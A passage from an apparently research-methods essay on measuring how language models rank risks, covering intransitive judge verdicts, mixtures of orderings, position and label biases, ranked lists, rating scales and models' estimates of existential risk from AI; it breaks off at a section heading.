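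Much of the data on cycles comes from language models that judge the quality of texts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the replies of 20 models to a varied set of instructions. For four selected triples of models, the three verdicts were not transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge and on 21% to 23% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were close in quality.

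These rates depend heavily on how Xu and colleagues handled ties. They treated any average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted a triple as non-transitive if, for example, A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C. A judge with a single ordering that couldn't detect small differences would produce the same pattern. Without the tie rule, the rates fall to between 0.25% and 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the weaker judge has the higher rate in only two of the four triples. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may follow fixed habits, such as favouring longer replies, and consistently favouring longer replies produces transitive preferences.

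Position bias contributed heavily to the remaining cases. In the triple with the closest models, Xu and colleagues found 68 non-transitive instructions under the tie rule, and in 67 of them at least one of the three verdicts changed when the positions of the replies were swapped. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first reduced the position bias but raised the number of non-transitive instructions to 153.

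Averaging removed almost all the cycles. When the team combined the verdicts on all instructions, with both orders and two calls per order, the 20 models formed no majority cycle. With a single call in a random order, one cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. Rankings based on a common opponent still depended on which model filled that role, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 choices. A researcher who compared each risk with one reference risk, such as nuclear war, could run into the same problem, so comparing every pair is safer.

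Cycle rates in other studies vary with the model and the material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers judgments of long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Like *Utility Engineering*, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that more capable models produce fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on material from Quora. But models with strong position bias also had more cycles. Without those models, the correlation on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, was −0.25 and not statistically significant. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from a decline in position bias.

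### Seven models and four tasks

Most of this work treats cycles as errors to reduce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent in itself, much as in Condorcet's case. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 items each:

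- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, from an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

The fifty items, none of which is a risk, make 1,225 pairs. Each pair appeared several times in every combination of four wordings and two orders, with randomly drawn letters as labels.

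The team first sorted the items by win rate, which they call the Borda count. For each triple A, B, C in that order, they calculated how far the answers fell short of strong transitivity:

deficit = max( max( p(A,B), p(B,C) ) − p(A,C), 0 )

They then averaged this over all triples. The average is 0 in the invented risk table, but in real data chance alone produces some deficit. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of beating another can only rise with the gap between their win rates, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

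To check whether the deficits came from mixing different wordings and orders, the team repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess over chance remained in all eight, and for most models it was largest on the moral choices.

To describe the answers, they used a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

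For each answer, the model draws ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to that ordering's latent scores θ. The fit allows up to five orderings and gives an effective number of orderings, which is 2 when two orderings have equal shares and 1.4 when their shares are 90% and 10%.

The table shows the effective number of orderings for each model and task. The figure in brackets is the median excess deficit across the eight combinations, in percentage points. An asterisk marks fits that failed the paper's convergence checks, and a dash means the paper lists no deficit.

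| Model | Moral choices | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) | 4.1 (2.1) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) | 2.0 (1.9) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) | 1.0 (4.1) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) | 1.0 (3.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) | 1.0 (7.7) |
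| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) | 4.5 (5.5) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.0) | 3.0* (–) |

People also answered the moral task, and the fit split their answers into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, to doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the largest human one. The correlation between Gemma 4 31B's overall ordering and that of Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family, is only 0.06.

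More orderings mean more parameters, which can fit noise, so the team tested the mixture on held-out pairs, a fifth of all pairs at a time. It predicted the answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral choices and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and cities, even though the fit had found several orderings for most models there, so those extra orderings may describe quirks of particular pairs.

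### Denver and other factual mistakes

The factual tasks have a correct ordering, which makes the errors easier to interpret. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. In two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, with weights of 29% and 12%, it ranks third, nearly level with New York, but in the ordering with the most weight it ranks 41st. The strong condition failed in 13.8% of triples that included Denver, compared with an average of 5.7%. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors cluster around certain items. An appendix gives an overall failure rate of 42% for the same model and task, so the two rates must come from different ways of counting failures, and only the contrast between Denver and the average is informative.

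A model's answers can be transitive and still wrong, as they would be if DeepSeek-R1 14B always placed Denver third. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o repeated many mistakes across different phrasings and languages. But it often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. Agreement between several phrasings of a pair question is therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same ordering in another format.

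Other work suggests two reasons a model might misplace an item only some of the time, neither of which requires a second ordering of all the cities. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares models' choices between entities, such as two rivers, with the numbers the same models give for each. It then tests whether popularity, order of mention or similarity in meaning can explain the choices that conflict with those numbers. Denver is famous for its size, so a tendency to pick the better-known city could lift it in some runs, though this is my guess, not a finding of either paper. Errors can also come from the reasoning itself. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that were asked how A relates to B, worked out how B relates to A, and failed to reverse the result.

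### Can a single ordering explain the deficits?

The test used by Chawla and colleagues rules out a single ordering with the same noise for every item. They conclude more broadly that no single ordering can explain the answers, but strong transitivity can also fail in a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which still has a single ordering.

Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 9. The chances of winning are

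- A over B: Φ(1 / √1) = 84%
- B over C: Φ(1 / √9.5) = 63%
- A over C: Φ(2 / √9.5) = 74%

A's win rate against C is ten points lower than its win rate against B, because C's score sometimes jumps far above its mean. Every majority choice still agrees with a single ordering: A, B, C. Denver looks a good deal like C. One ordering in which Denver's score is unusually unstable might describe the answers about as well as three orderings of all 50 cities.

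*Utility Engineering* fitted a separate variance to each outcome, so Chawla and colleagues' test doesn't cover its approach, although they list it among those the test rejects. Their held-out comparison doesn't include a model with separate variances either, so the mixture's better predictions show only that it beats a Bradley–Terry model with equal noise.

The paper's table also shows that a mixture of orderings can't explain every deficit. OLMo 3 7B has the largest deficit on half-lives, 7.7 points, but the fit found only one ordering there. A single Bradley–Terry ordering with coin tosses satisfies strong transitivity, so it can't produce a deficit that size. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B show the same mismatch on half-lives.

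A majority cycle would be stronger evidence. In a Thurstonian model with independent, normally distributed scores, the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, so a majority cycle can't occur. A cycle still wouldn't be decisive, because independent scores with other distributions can produce one. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine cases. But with three independent scores, the weakest win in a cycle can't exceed about 62%, so a cycle with two-thirds majorities throughout, like Condorcet's, would rule out any explanation based on independent scores.

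The triple with the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a cycle of this kind, but 50 items make 19,600 triples, so a few such cycles could occur by chance. The paper's results table reports average deficits and a related measure of how far triples depart from a common scale. Counting majority cycles and comparing the count to chance would test the paper's main claim more directly.

### Position and label effects

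Repeating the test within a fixed order of options sounds like a control for position bias, but it leaves the bias in place. Suppose a model prefers unemployment to the pandemic and the pandemic to the cyberattack, each with a probability of 60%, and unemployment to the cyberattack with 69%. These values fit a single Bradley–Terry ordering. Now suppose the prompt always lists the pandemic before the cyberattack and the cyberattack before unemployment, and the model takes the first option 40% of the time whatever it says. The results are

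- pandemic over cyberattack: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 76%
- cyberattack over unemployment: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 59%
- pandemic over unemployment: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 64%

The last figure should be at least 76%, so a uniform position bias creates a 12-point deficit. Averaging over both orders would remove the deficit, because a uniform bias then shrinks every margin by the same factor. Chawla and colleagues also found excess deficits in their pooled data, which contain both orders, so uniform position bias can't be the whole explanation.

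Bias that differs between pairs could still distort the pooled data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studies choices between investment portfolios, finds that position bias emerges among nearly identical options. If the bias depended only on how close two items were in the ordering, it would do no harm here, because it would shrink the narrow margins most and leave the wide ones wide, as strong transitivity requires. A deficit appears when the bias is strong between items that are far apart in the ordering. If A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, a single Bradley–Terry ordering implies that A beats C 84% of the time, but a bias of 0.6 in that pair alone would reduce the average to 64%. This could happen if A and C have similar descriptions but are far apart in the ordering.

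Llama 4's results in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) show that the outcome of a transitivity test can depend on the order of the options. The paper sorted descriptions of moral violations into six levels of severity. At the third level, Llama 4's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles when the descriptions were in one order, but not when they were reversed. At the most severe level, its choices among one set of three principles were intransitive in both orders, which is harder to attribute to the order of the options.

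The letters used to label the items could also cause cycles. In the procedure as published, Chawla and colleagues draw two letters once for each pair and appear to keep each letter with its item when the order changes. A model that favours the letter K would then favour the same item every time that pair came up, and averaging over both orders wouldn't help. If three items were otherwise tied, this preference would decide each pair more or less at random and produce a cycle in about a quarter of such triples. The appendix mentions a check within fixed labels, but the reported controls cover only wording and order. A cleaner test would draw new letters for every question and average both orders within each wording.

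Label effects can't explain all the results, though, because the letter drawn for one pair carries no information about other pairs and so can't improve predictions for pairs left out of the fit. The gains on moral choices and half-lives suggest that those answers contain some structure that a single Bradley–Terry scale misses. This structure may consist of several orderings, a few unstable items, or noise correlated between items. The paper acknowledges that its method can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings, and that no independent evidence confirms the orderings it found. It suggests looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

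The number of orderings is also uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered known orderings well when there were few of them, but less well when there were five, the most the fit allows. Effective counts of 4.9 and 4.5 are close to that maximum and may mean that no small number of orderings fits. The models in the study have 7 to 35 billion parameters, and none is a frontier closed model, so the results may not apply to the systems whose rankings attract the most attention.

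### What a mixture would mean for a ranking of risks

A mixture can produce a ranking that none of its orderings contains. In this invented example, a model follows one ordering in 60% of its answers and another in 40%:

| Risk | Position in the 60% ordering | Position in the 40% ordering | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Pandemic | 1 | 5 | 60% |
| Disinformation | 3 | 3 | 50% |
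| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| Unemployment | 4 | 4 | 25% |

Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores would both rank the cyberattack as the top risk, although neither ordering has it first. The pandemic beats every other risk in 60% of answers, so a method that counts only majority wins would put the pandemic first. If the model followed the same two orderings when asked once for its top risk, it would answer "pandemic" or "loss of control".

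*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when choices depend on a context the researcher doesn't observe, Bradley–Terry scores follow the win rates rather than the average of the underlying values. A risk that is slightly worse than most others in every ordering can therefore rank above one that is catastrophic in some orderings and minor in the rest.

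The example contains no majority cycle because the more common ordering wins every pair. Its average deficit is still 8 points, about as large as those of DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 3 12B on moral choices. Answers without majority cycles can therefore still come from a mixture of orderings, although a deficit alone doesn't prove that they do.

If one unstable item causes the deficits, the researcher can report that item's position as uncertain and keep the rest of the ordering. If the answers come from a mixture of orderings, a single list is misleading however many answers go into it, and the researcher should report each ordering with its share. One way to tell the two cases apart is to make ambiguous items more specific. For example, if "loss of control over AI" moves up and down the list, the researcher can replace it with "a sudden AI takeover" and "gradual dependence on AI" and ask about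 all the pairs again. If the deficits disappear, the model probably had one ordering but read the original phrase in two ways.

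## Ranked lists and rating scales

A model can also sort all the risks in one reply, or score each risk so that the researcher can sort the scores. Both formats need far fewer answers than comparing the risks in pairs. Neither format can produce a cycle, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that the ordering is stable.

### How a model writes a ranked list

A model writes a list from the top down. It names one risk, which becomes part of the text, and then chooses the next from those that are left. The Plackett–Luce model describes this process by giving each item a positive weight w. The chance that an item comes next is its weight divided by the total weight of the items not yet on the list. If w₁ is the weight of the item in first place, w₂ that of the item in second place, and so on, the probability of the whole order is

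P(order) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂ / (w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ / wₙ

Suppose the cyberattack has a weight of 5, the pandemic 3 and unemployment 2. The cyberattack comes first with probability 5/10. The pandemic then comes second with probability 3/5, which leaves unemployment third. This order therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The table shows all six orders.

| First | Second | Third | Probability |
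|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Pandemic | Unemployment | 0.300 |
| Cyberattack | Unemployment | Pandemic | 0.200 |
| Pandemic | Cyberattack | Unemployment | 0.214 |
| Pandemic | Unemployment | Cyberattack | 0.086 |
| Unemployment | Cyberattack | Pandemic | 0.125 |
| Unemployment | Pandemic | Cyberattack | 0.075 |

The cyberattack ranks above the pandemic in three of these orders, whose probabilities add up to 62.5%. It should also win 5/(5 + 3) = 62.5% of direct comparisons with the pandemic. The two figures agree for any weights, because Plackett–Luce extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists, with each weight equal to e raised to the item's latent score.

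A researcher could test whether lists and pairs share one ordering by collecting 100 lists and 100 pair answers and comparing how often the cyberattack ranks above the pandemic in each. Each share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. A model that mixes several orderings will still give similar shares if the mix is the same in both formats, so a larger gap suggests an effect of the format and not just a mixture.

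Plackett–Luce is likely to fail in some cases. It assumes that writing down a risk only removes it from the remaining choices, but the name stays in the text and may influence what follows. After "cyberattack", a language model might continue with another digital risk, or pick a biological one for variety. The model also can't go back and move a risk up the list, unless it drafts the list in its reasoning first.

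### The order of the input list

The prompt has to list the risks in some order, and this order can affect the model's ranking. A common remedy is permutation self-consistency, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Found in the Middle*. They shuffled the input 20 times, collected a ranking each time, and computed the central ranking, the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the 20 rankings. With five risks, a program can find the central ranking by checking all 120 orders.

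One of their tests was to sort ten arithmetic expressions by value. The typical single ranking from GPT-4 had a Kendall's tau of 0.835 with the correct order, and the central ranking had 0.896. For GPT-3.5, tau rose from 0.640 to 0.752. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement that twenty did. Raising the temperature did not work as well as shuffling. Like counterbalancing in pair questions, shuffling cancels only errors that vary with the order of the input, so a bias towards dramatic-sounding risks would remain.

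More recent measurements show that input order still matters, at least in small models. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters rank 25 films or books for a user. They shuffled each list 20 times and read the rankings from the probabilities of the items' labels, which avoided random variation from sampling. The average tau between the rankings from two shuffles was 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and the data, which means that the two rankings put 15% to 21% of the pairs in opposite orders.

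Averaging three shuffles raised the agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80. A slower method did better, at 0.76 to 0.83. It takes only the top item from each ranking, removes it from the input, reshuffles the rest and repeats the ranking. This took 25 passes for 25 items, but five risks would need only five passes.

Another method in the comparison used the input positions to correct the ranking. In the setting that Bito and colleagues examined, it gave each position a more equal chance of reaching the top five. But the rankings from different shuffles barely agreed, with a tau below 0.13 in every setting. Researchers therefore have to compare the rankings themselves, as well as check that no position does better on average.

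Testing two input orders is not enough to show that a model's ranking of risks is stable, because a third could still change it even if the first two produce the same ranking. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, measured how much two 7-billion-parameter models' rankings of 20 items changed between two input orders, and whether this predicted how much they would change across four new ones. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.28. They rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four orders included the original two, but only because both measurements then used some of the same rankings.

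Du also checked whether averaging brought the rankings closer to an external target, in which popular and obscure items receive shares of prominence in line with their relevance. On average it did for films, but it moved the rankings for the other dataset further from the target. Averaging makes a ranking less dependent on the input order, but not necessarily more accurate.

The top choice can be especially unstable when the options are alike. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model had to pick the best of eight candidate database queries. When the candidates were reordered, it picked the same one only 19% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. The paper's best method of combining shuffles raised this to 33%. Several candidates may have been equally good, which would make a changed pick harmless. A model might also consider two risks about equally likely, but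 a headline about the "top risk" would then depend on the order of the options.

Input order causes less trouble in web search, where most of this research comes from. *ResRank* (2026), a system that sorts search results, lost more than 6 points on a standard benchmark when the input list was reversed. The paper argues that this matters less in practice because an earlier search step already puts the results in roughly the right order. Risks don't come already sorted, and a researcher who lists them as they come to mind will probably start with the most prominent ones. A model that tends to keep the input order would then rank those risks near the top, which would look like agreement with the researcher.

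Changing the labels is unlikely to help with position bias. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) found that the bias remained when letters replaced numbers. The paper instead estimates the model's bias towards each position and subtracts it. For a very small Qwen model, this worked at least as well as averaging ten shuffles and took only one extra pass. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, while shuffling works with any model.

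With five risks, five prompts are enough to put each risk in each position once. The researcher starts with any order and moves the first risk to the end for each new prompt. This design keeps most neighbouring risks together, so the five reversed orders or some random ones are worth adding.

### Missing, invented and similar items

A model asked to rank a list may leave out items or add new ones. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked a model to put a selection of US presidents in order. The model omitted at least one name in 42 of 200 trials, and in 64 it included presidents who weren't in the prompt. The paper suggests that the model fell back on the full list it had learned in training. A model that has read many lists of global risks could similarly add climate change to a list of AI risks.

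Dropping the incomplete lists can bias the ordering. Suppose a model tends to omit loss of control in runs where it would otherwise rank that risk low. The complete lists would then come mostly from the other runs, and loss of control would rank too high. *SortBench* (2025), a test of how well models sort lists, measures missing and added items separately from sorting errors. A study of risks should also report how often each risk is missing.

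Software can prevent these errors by restricting the model to unused labels, as Du did. This guarantees a complete list, but it forces the model to rank items it would have left out, much as a pair question forces it to pick a winner.

Long lists used to exceed the prompt's length limit. Tang and colleagues describe systems that sort one window of search results at a time, moving from the back of the list to the front. An item that starts at the back has to rank near the top of each window to reach the front. For a hundred risks, a fairer method is to have the model sort many random groups of ten and fit Plackett–Luce weights to all the lists together.

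Adding or removing an item provides another test of whether the weights describe the model's choices. If they do, a new risk takes first places from all the others in proportion to their weights, and the cyberattack still ranks above the pandemic in 62.5% of lists. The prediction is most likely to fail when the new item resembles an old one. Suppose the researcher replaces "a cyberattack on infrastructure" with "a cyberattack on power grids" and "a cyberattack on hospitals", each with a weight of 5. Plackett–Luce then predicts these shares of first places:

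| Risk | Plackett–Luce | Model that first chooses the type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power grids | 33% | 25% |
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 33% | 25% |
| Pandemic | 20% | 30% |
| Unemployment | 13% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the model first chooses a cyberattack, a pandemic or unemployment with probabilities in the ratio 5:3:2 and, if it chooses a cyberattack, picks one of the two at random. The pandemic then comes first most often, although it would still lose 62.5% of direct comparisons with either cyberattack. A researcher who reports only the most frequent top risk could therefore change the result by splitting a category in two. Using both versions of the list would reveal this.

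### Ratings and ties

In a rating question, the model scores one risk at a time and doesn't have to compare it with another. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of risks, and if each question starts a new conversation, adding a risk can't affect the existing scores.

But the scores often bunch together. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models how likely they were to do various risky things, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Ten of the items were unethical acts, such as shoplifting or driving after drinking. Five models rated all ten at 1, so their answers don't show which act they would be least willing to commit. For a list of 106 unethical acts, the team used a seven-point scale to capture finer differences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer.

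Scores for grave AI risks could bunch at the high end of a severity scale. If a model gives five risks only the scores 5, 6 and 7, at least two pairs must tie. The researcher can report the ties or break them with further questions. Listing tied risks alphabetically or in questionnaire order would add a ranking that the model never gave.

The labels on the scale matter too. If a researcher changes the top label from "very likely" to "almost certain", a model may lower all its scores. The order stays the same if all the scores fall by the same amount, unless several reach the bottom of the scale and tie.

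A score's position in the list of options can also affect the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied models that rate texts. GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first option, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B leaned towards the last, and GPT-OSS-120B barely leaned either way. Varying the order of the options mainly helped the models with a strong lean. As in pair questions, a lean of constant strength narrows the gaps between items but keeps their order.

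### Scores that contradict direct comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' scores for written answers agreed with their direct comparisons of the same answers. It counted a contradiction whenever the two disagreed, including when the scores were equal but the comparison had a winner, or when the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. The table shows the share of pairs with a contradiction.

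| Model | Five-point scale | 100-point scale, averaged over probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% |

These rates overstate how often the answer with the lower score won. Two unrelated scores spread evenly over five points will tie in 20% of pairs, so ties could account for a large part of the first column. Position bias probably adds to the count too, because the standard procedure runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. That tie counts as a contradiction whenever the two scores are different.

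The second column shows how much finer-grained scores help. The model rates each answer out of 100, and the final score is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. The same calculation works on a seven-point scale. Suppose a model rates the cyberattack 6 with 80% probability and 7 with 20%, and the pandemic 6 with 80% and 5 with 20%. The most probable score for both risks is 6, but their averages are 6.2 and 5.8. If the researcher can't see the probabilities, averaging many repeated ratings gives about the same result.

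In Wang and colleagues' results, finer scores removed about a third of the contradictions for Llama 3.1 70B but only a fifth for GPT-4o. The information lost on a coarse scale, which they consider the main cause, therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation, especially for GPT-4o. Comparing two answers side by side may also draw attention to differences that the model misses when it sees each answer alone. Similarly, people focus on different features of a gamble when they choose between gambles than when they price them.

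A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in 58.75% of pairs, twice the rate of the original. The paper suggests that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge text. The result comes from one small model and may not apply to current reasoning models.

For a ranking of risks, counting reversals separately from ties would be more informative. If a model scores the cyberattack and disinformation both at 6 and then picks the cyberattack in a direct comparison, the comparison adds detail that the scores lack. But if it scores the pandemic at 5 and then picks it over the cyberattack, the two formats give different orders.

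### Socially desirable answers

Rating scales make it easy to give a good impression. Personality questionnaires often use a Likert scale, on which respondents mark how much they agree with a statement or how accurately it describes them, so someone who wants to look good can rate themselves highly on every desirable trait. Forced choice makes this harder because the respondent has to choose between two statements, which may both be flattering.

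*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rating-scale and forced-choice questionnaires on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Forced choice showed the differences between models more clearly, and its results depended less on temperature. The clearer differences may not be more accurate, however, because they could also come from a model's habits in choosing between two options.

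*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this more directly by having nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented people with set levels of agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. The models answered each questionnaire once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

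Both questionnaires used the same 60 statements. In the Likert version, the model rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the graded forced-choice version, the team arranged the statements in 30 pairs, and the model marked on a seven-point scale which statement in each pair described the persona better and by how much. The scale has a midpoint, so the model doesn't have to choose one statement over the other, as it would in an ordinary forced choice.

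The statements in each pair were almost equally desirable. For example, "Am concerned about others" was paired with "Carry out my plans". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the largest gap within a pair was 0.18. Both models were among the nine under test, but their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's in a separate check on 100 words for character traits.

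The team fitted a score for each trait and calculated how far it moved between the two instructions:

d = average shift across personas / standard deviation of the shifts

A positive d means a shift in the desirable direction. On the Likert scale, all nine models shifted in this direction on all five traits, and for most of them the average d was above 0.5. Graded forced choice reduced the average shift for every model, typically to below 0.5 and in some cases to below 0.2, which the team treats as negligible. However, under honest instructions, its trait estimates usually correlated less well with the personas' true traits than the Likert estimates did, though most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because the pairs gave only 30 answers, while the ratings gave 60.

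The value of d also depends on how uniform the shifts are, so it will be large if every persona moves by about the same small amount. More importantly, the models were told to make a good impression. The experiment shows how far each format lets a model shift toward desirable answers, and a model without such instructions may shift less.

A model trained to sound responsible might rate every AI risk as serious. A pair question prevents this, because only one risk can win. The model could still favour the risk that sounds more responsible to worry about. Okada and colleagues dealt with this problem by matching the statements, but a researcher who wants to rank five particular risks has to compare all of them, matched or not. The researcher can still have people rate how responsible it sounds to worry about each risk, and check whether these ratings predict the winners.

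Forced choice imposes a winner even when two risks are equally serious, and it doesn't record how severe each risk is. A model that would rate all five risks negligible could give the same answers as one that would rate them all catastrophic. Researchers who need both severity and order can ask for ratings first, then use paired comparisons to examine the ties.

### Level and order in cybersecurity ratings

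*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) clearly illustrates the difference between level and order. It compares five models with 50 security and IT professionals. Both groups read 18 descriptions of a fictional supplier's security practices, such as its backups, staff training and software inventory, and rated the risk of each from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model did this five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

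The five models' ratings averaged 1.94, compared with 3.60 for the professionals, and the models' average was lower on all 18 items. Pinto and colleagues conclude that models underestimate cybersecurity risk. However, the items have no correct score, and the professionals disagreed widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44 points. Most of the descriptions were reassuring, so the professionals may have had less trust in what suppliers say about themselves.

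The agreement in order was better. The team reports a Pearson correlation of 0.81 between the models' average ratings and the professionals'. This coefficient measures how closely the ratings follow a straight line, and a single extreme item can raise it considerably. Here, the software inventory, which covered only about 85% of the supplier's software, got the highest average from both groups by a clear margin. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.66. Spearman's rho, which uses only the order, is about 0.67 for all 18 items. (Both figures are my calculations from the published averages.)

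The professionals and the models disagreed most about where to rank the hardware inventory, which covered about 98% of the supplier's equipment. The professionals ranked it joint sixth among the risks, while the models ranked it second from the bottom. The professionals may have worried about the missing 2% or doubted the figure.

The individual models also show that ratings can agree in order but differ in level. ChatGPT 5's average rating of 2.92 was closest to the professionals' average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Pearson correlation with them (0.86) despite averaging only 1.69. Gemini's low ratings do no harm when deciding which of the supplier's weaknesses to fix first, but they could change a decision about whether the supplier is safe enough to work with.

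Ratings can still obscure the order when they bunch near the bottom of the scale. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.00 on six of the 18 items, so its ratings can't order those six. The professionals' averages for the same items ranged from 2.9 to 3.7. Direct comparisons could show whether Claude would rank some of the six above others, as long as the researcher presented each pair in both orders and allowed ties.

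## Probabilities, supplied causes and open answers about AI risk

Probabilities can serve as a very fine rating scale, because a researcher can sort 7% above 5% just as they would sort a score of 6 above a score of 5. A model's probabilities also have to be consistent with one another, unlike severity scores, so a researcher can detect some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. An open question gives the model neither items to rank nor a scale, so the researcher has to build an ordering from whatever the model mentions.

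### One question to 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question comes word for word from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% interval around its probability, the most likely primary cause from a list of four, and a brief explanation.

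Kauk ran the prompt on 6 November 2026 at every reasoning setting each model offers, five times per setting. The 3,330 calls cost about $35. The table compares the models at their default settings with the researchers who answered the same question.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
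| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median is higher than the researchers', but their mean is lower because some researchers gave very high figures. Each model's figure is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered once, which makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are. But the study's reliability figures imply that single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers'.

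Estimates varied less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for models released before 5 March 2026. The average estimate did not clearly change. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens to 13.2% at $16. Extra reasoning barely changed the estimate, though maximum reasoning raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning.

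The probabilities concern a single outcome, so the study's only ranking of risks comes from the question about causes. Loss of control over AI, which the prompt calls "rogue AI", received 88% of the answers. Competitive pressure among AI developers and states received 10%, organisational failures 1%, and malicious use 0% after rounding.

### Repeatability within one prompt

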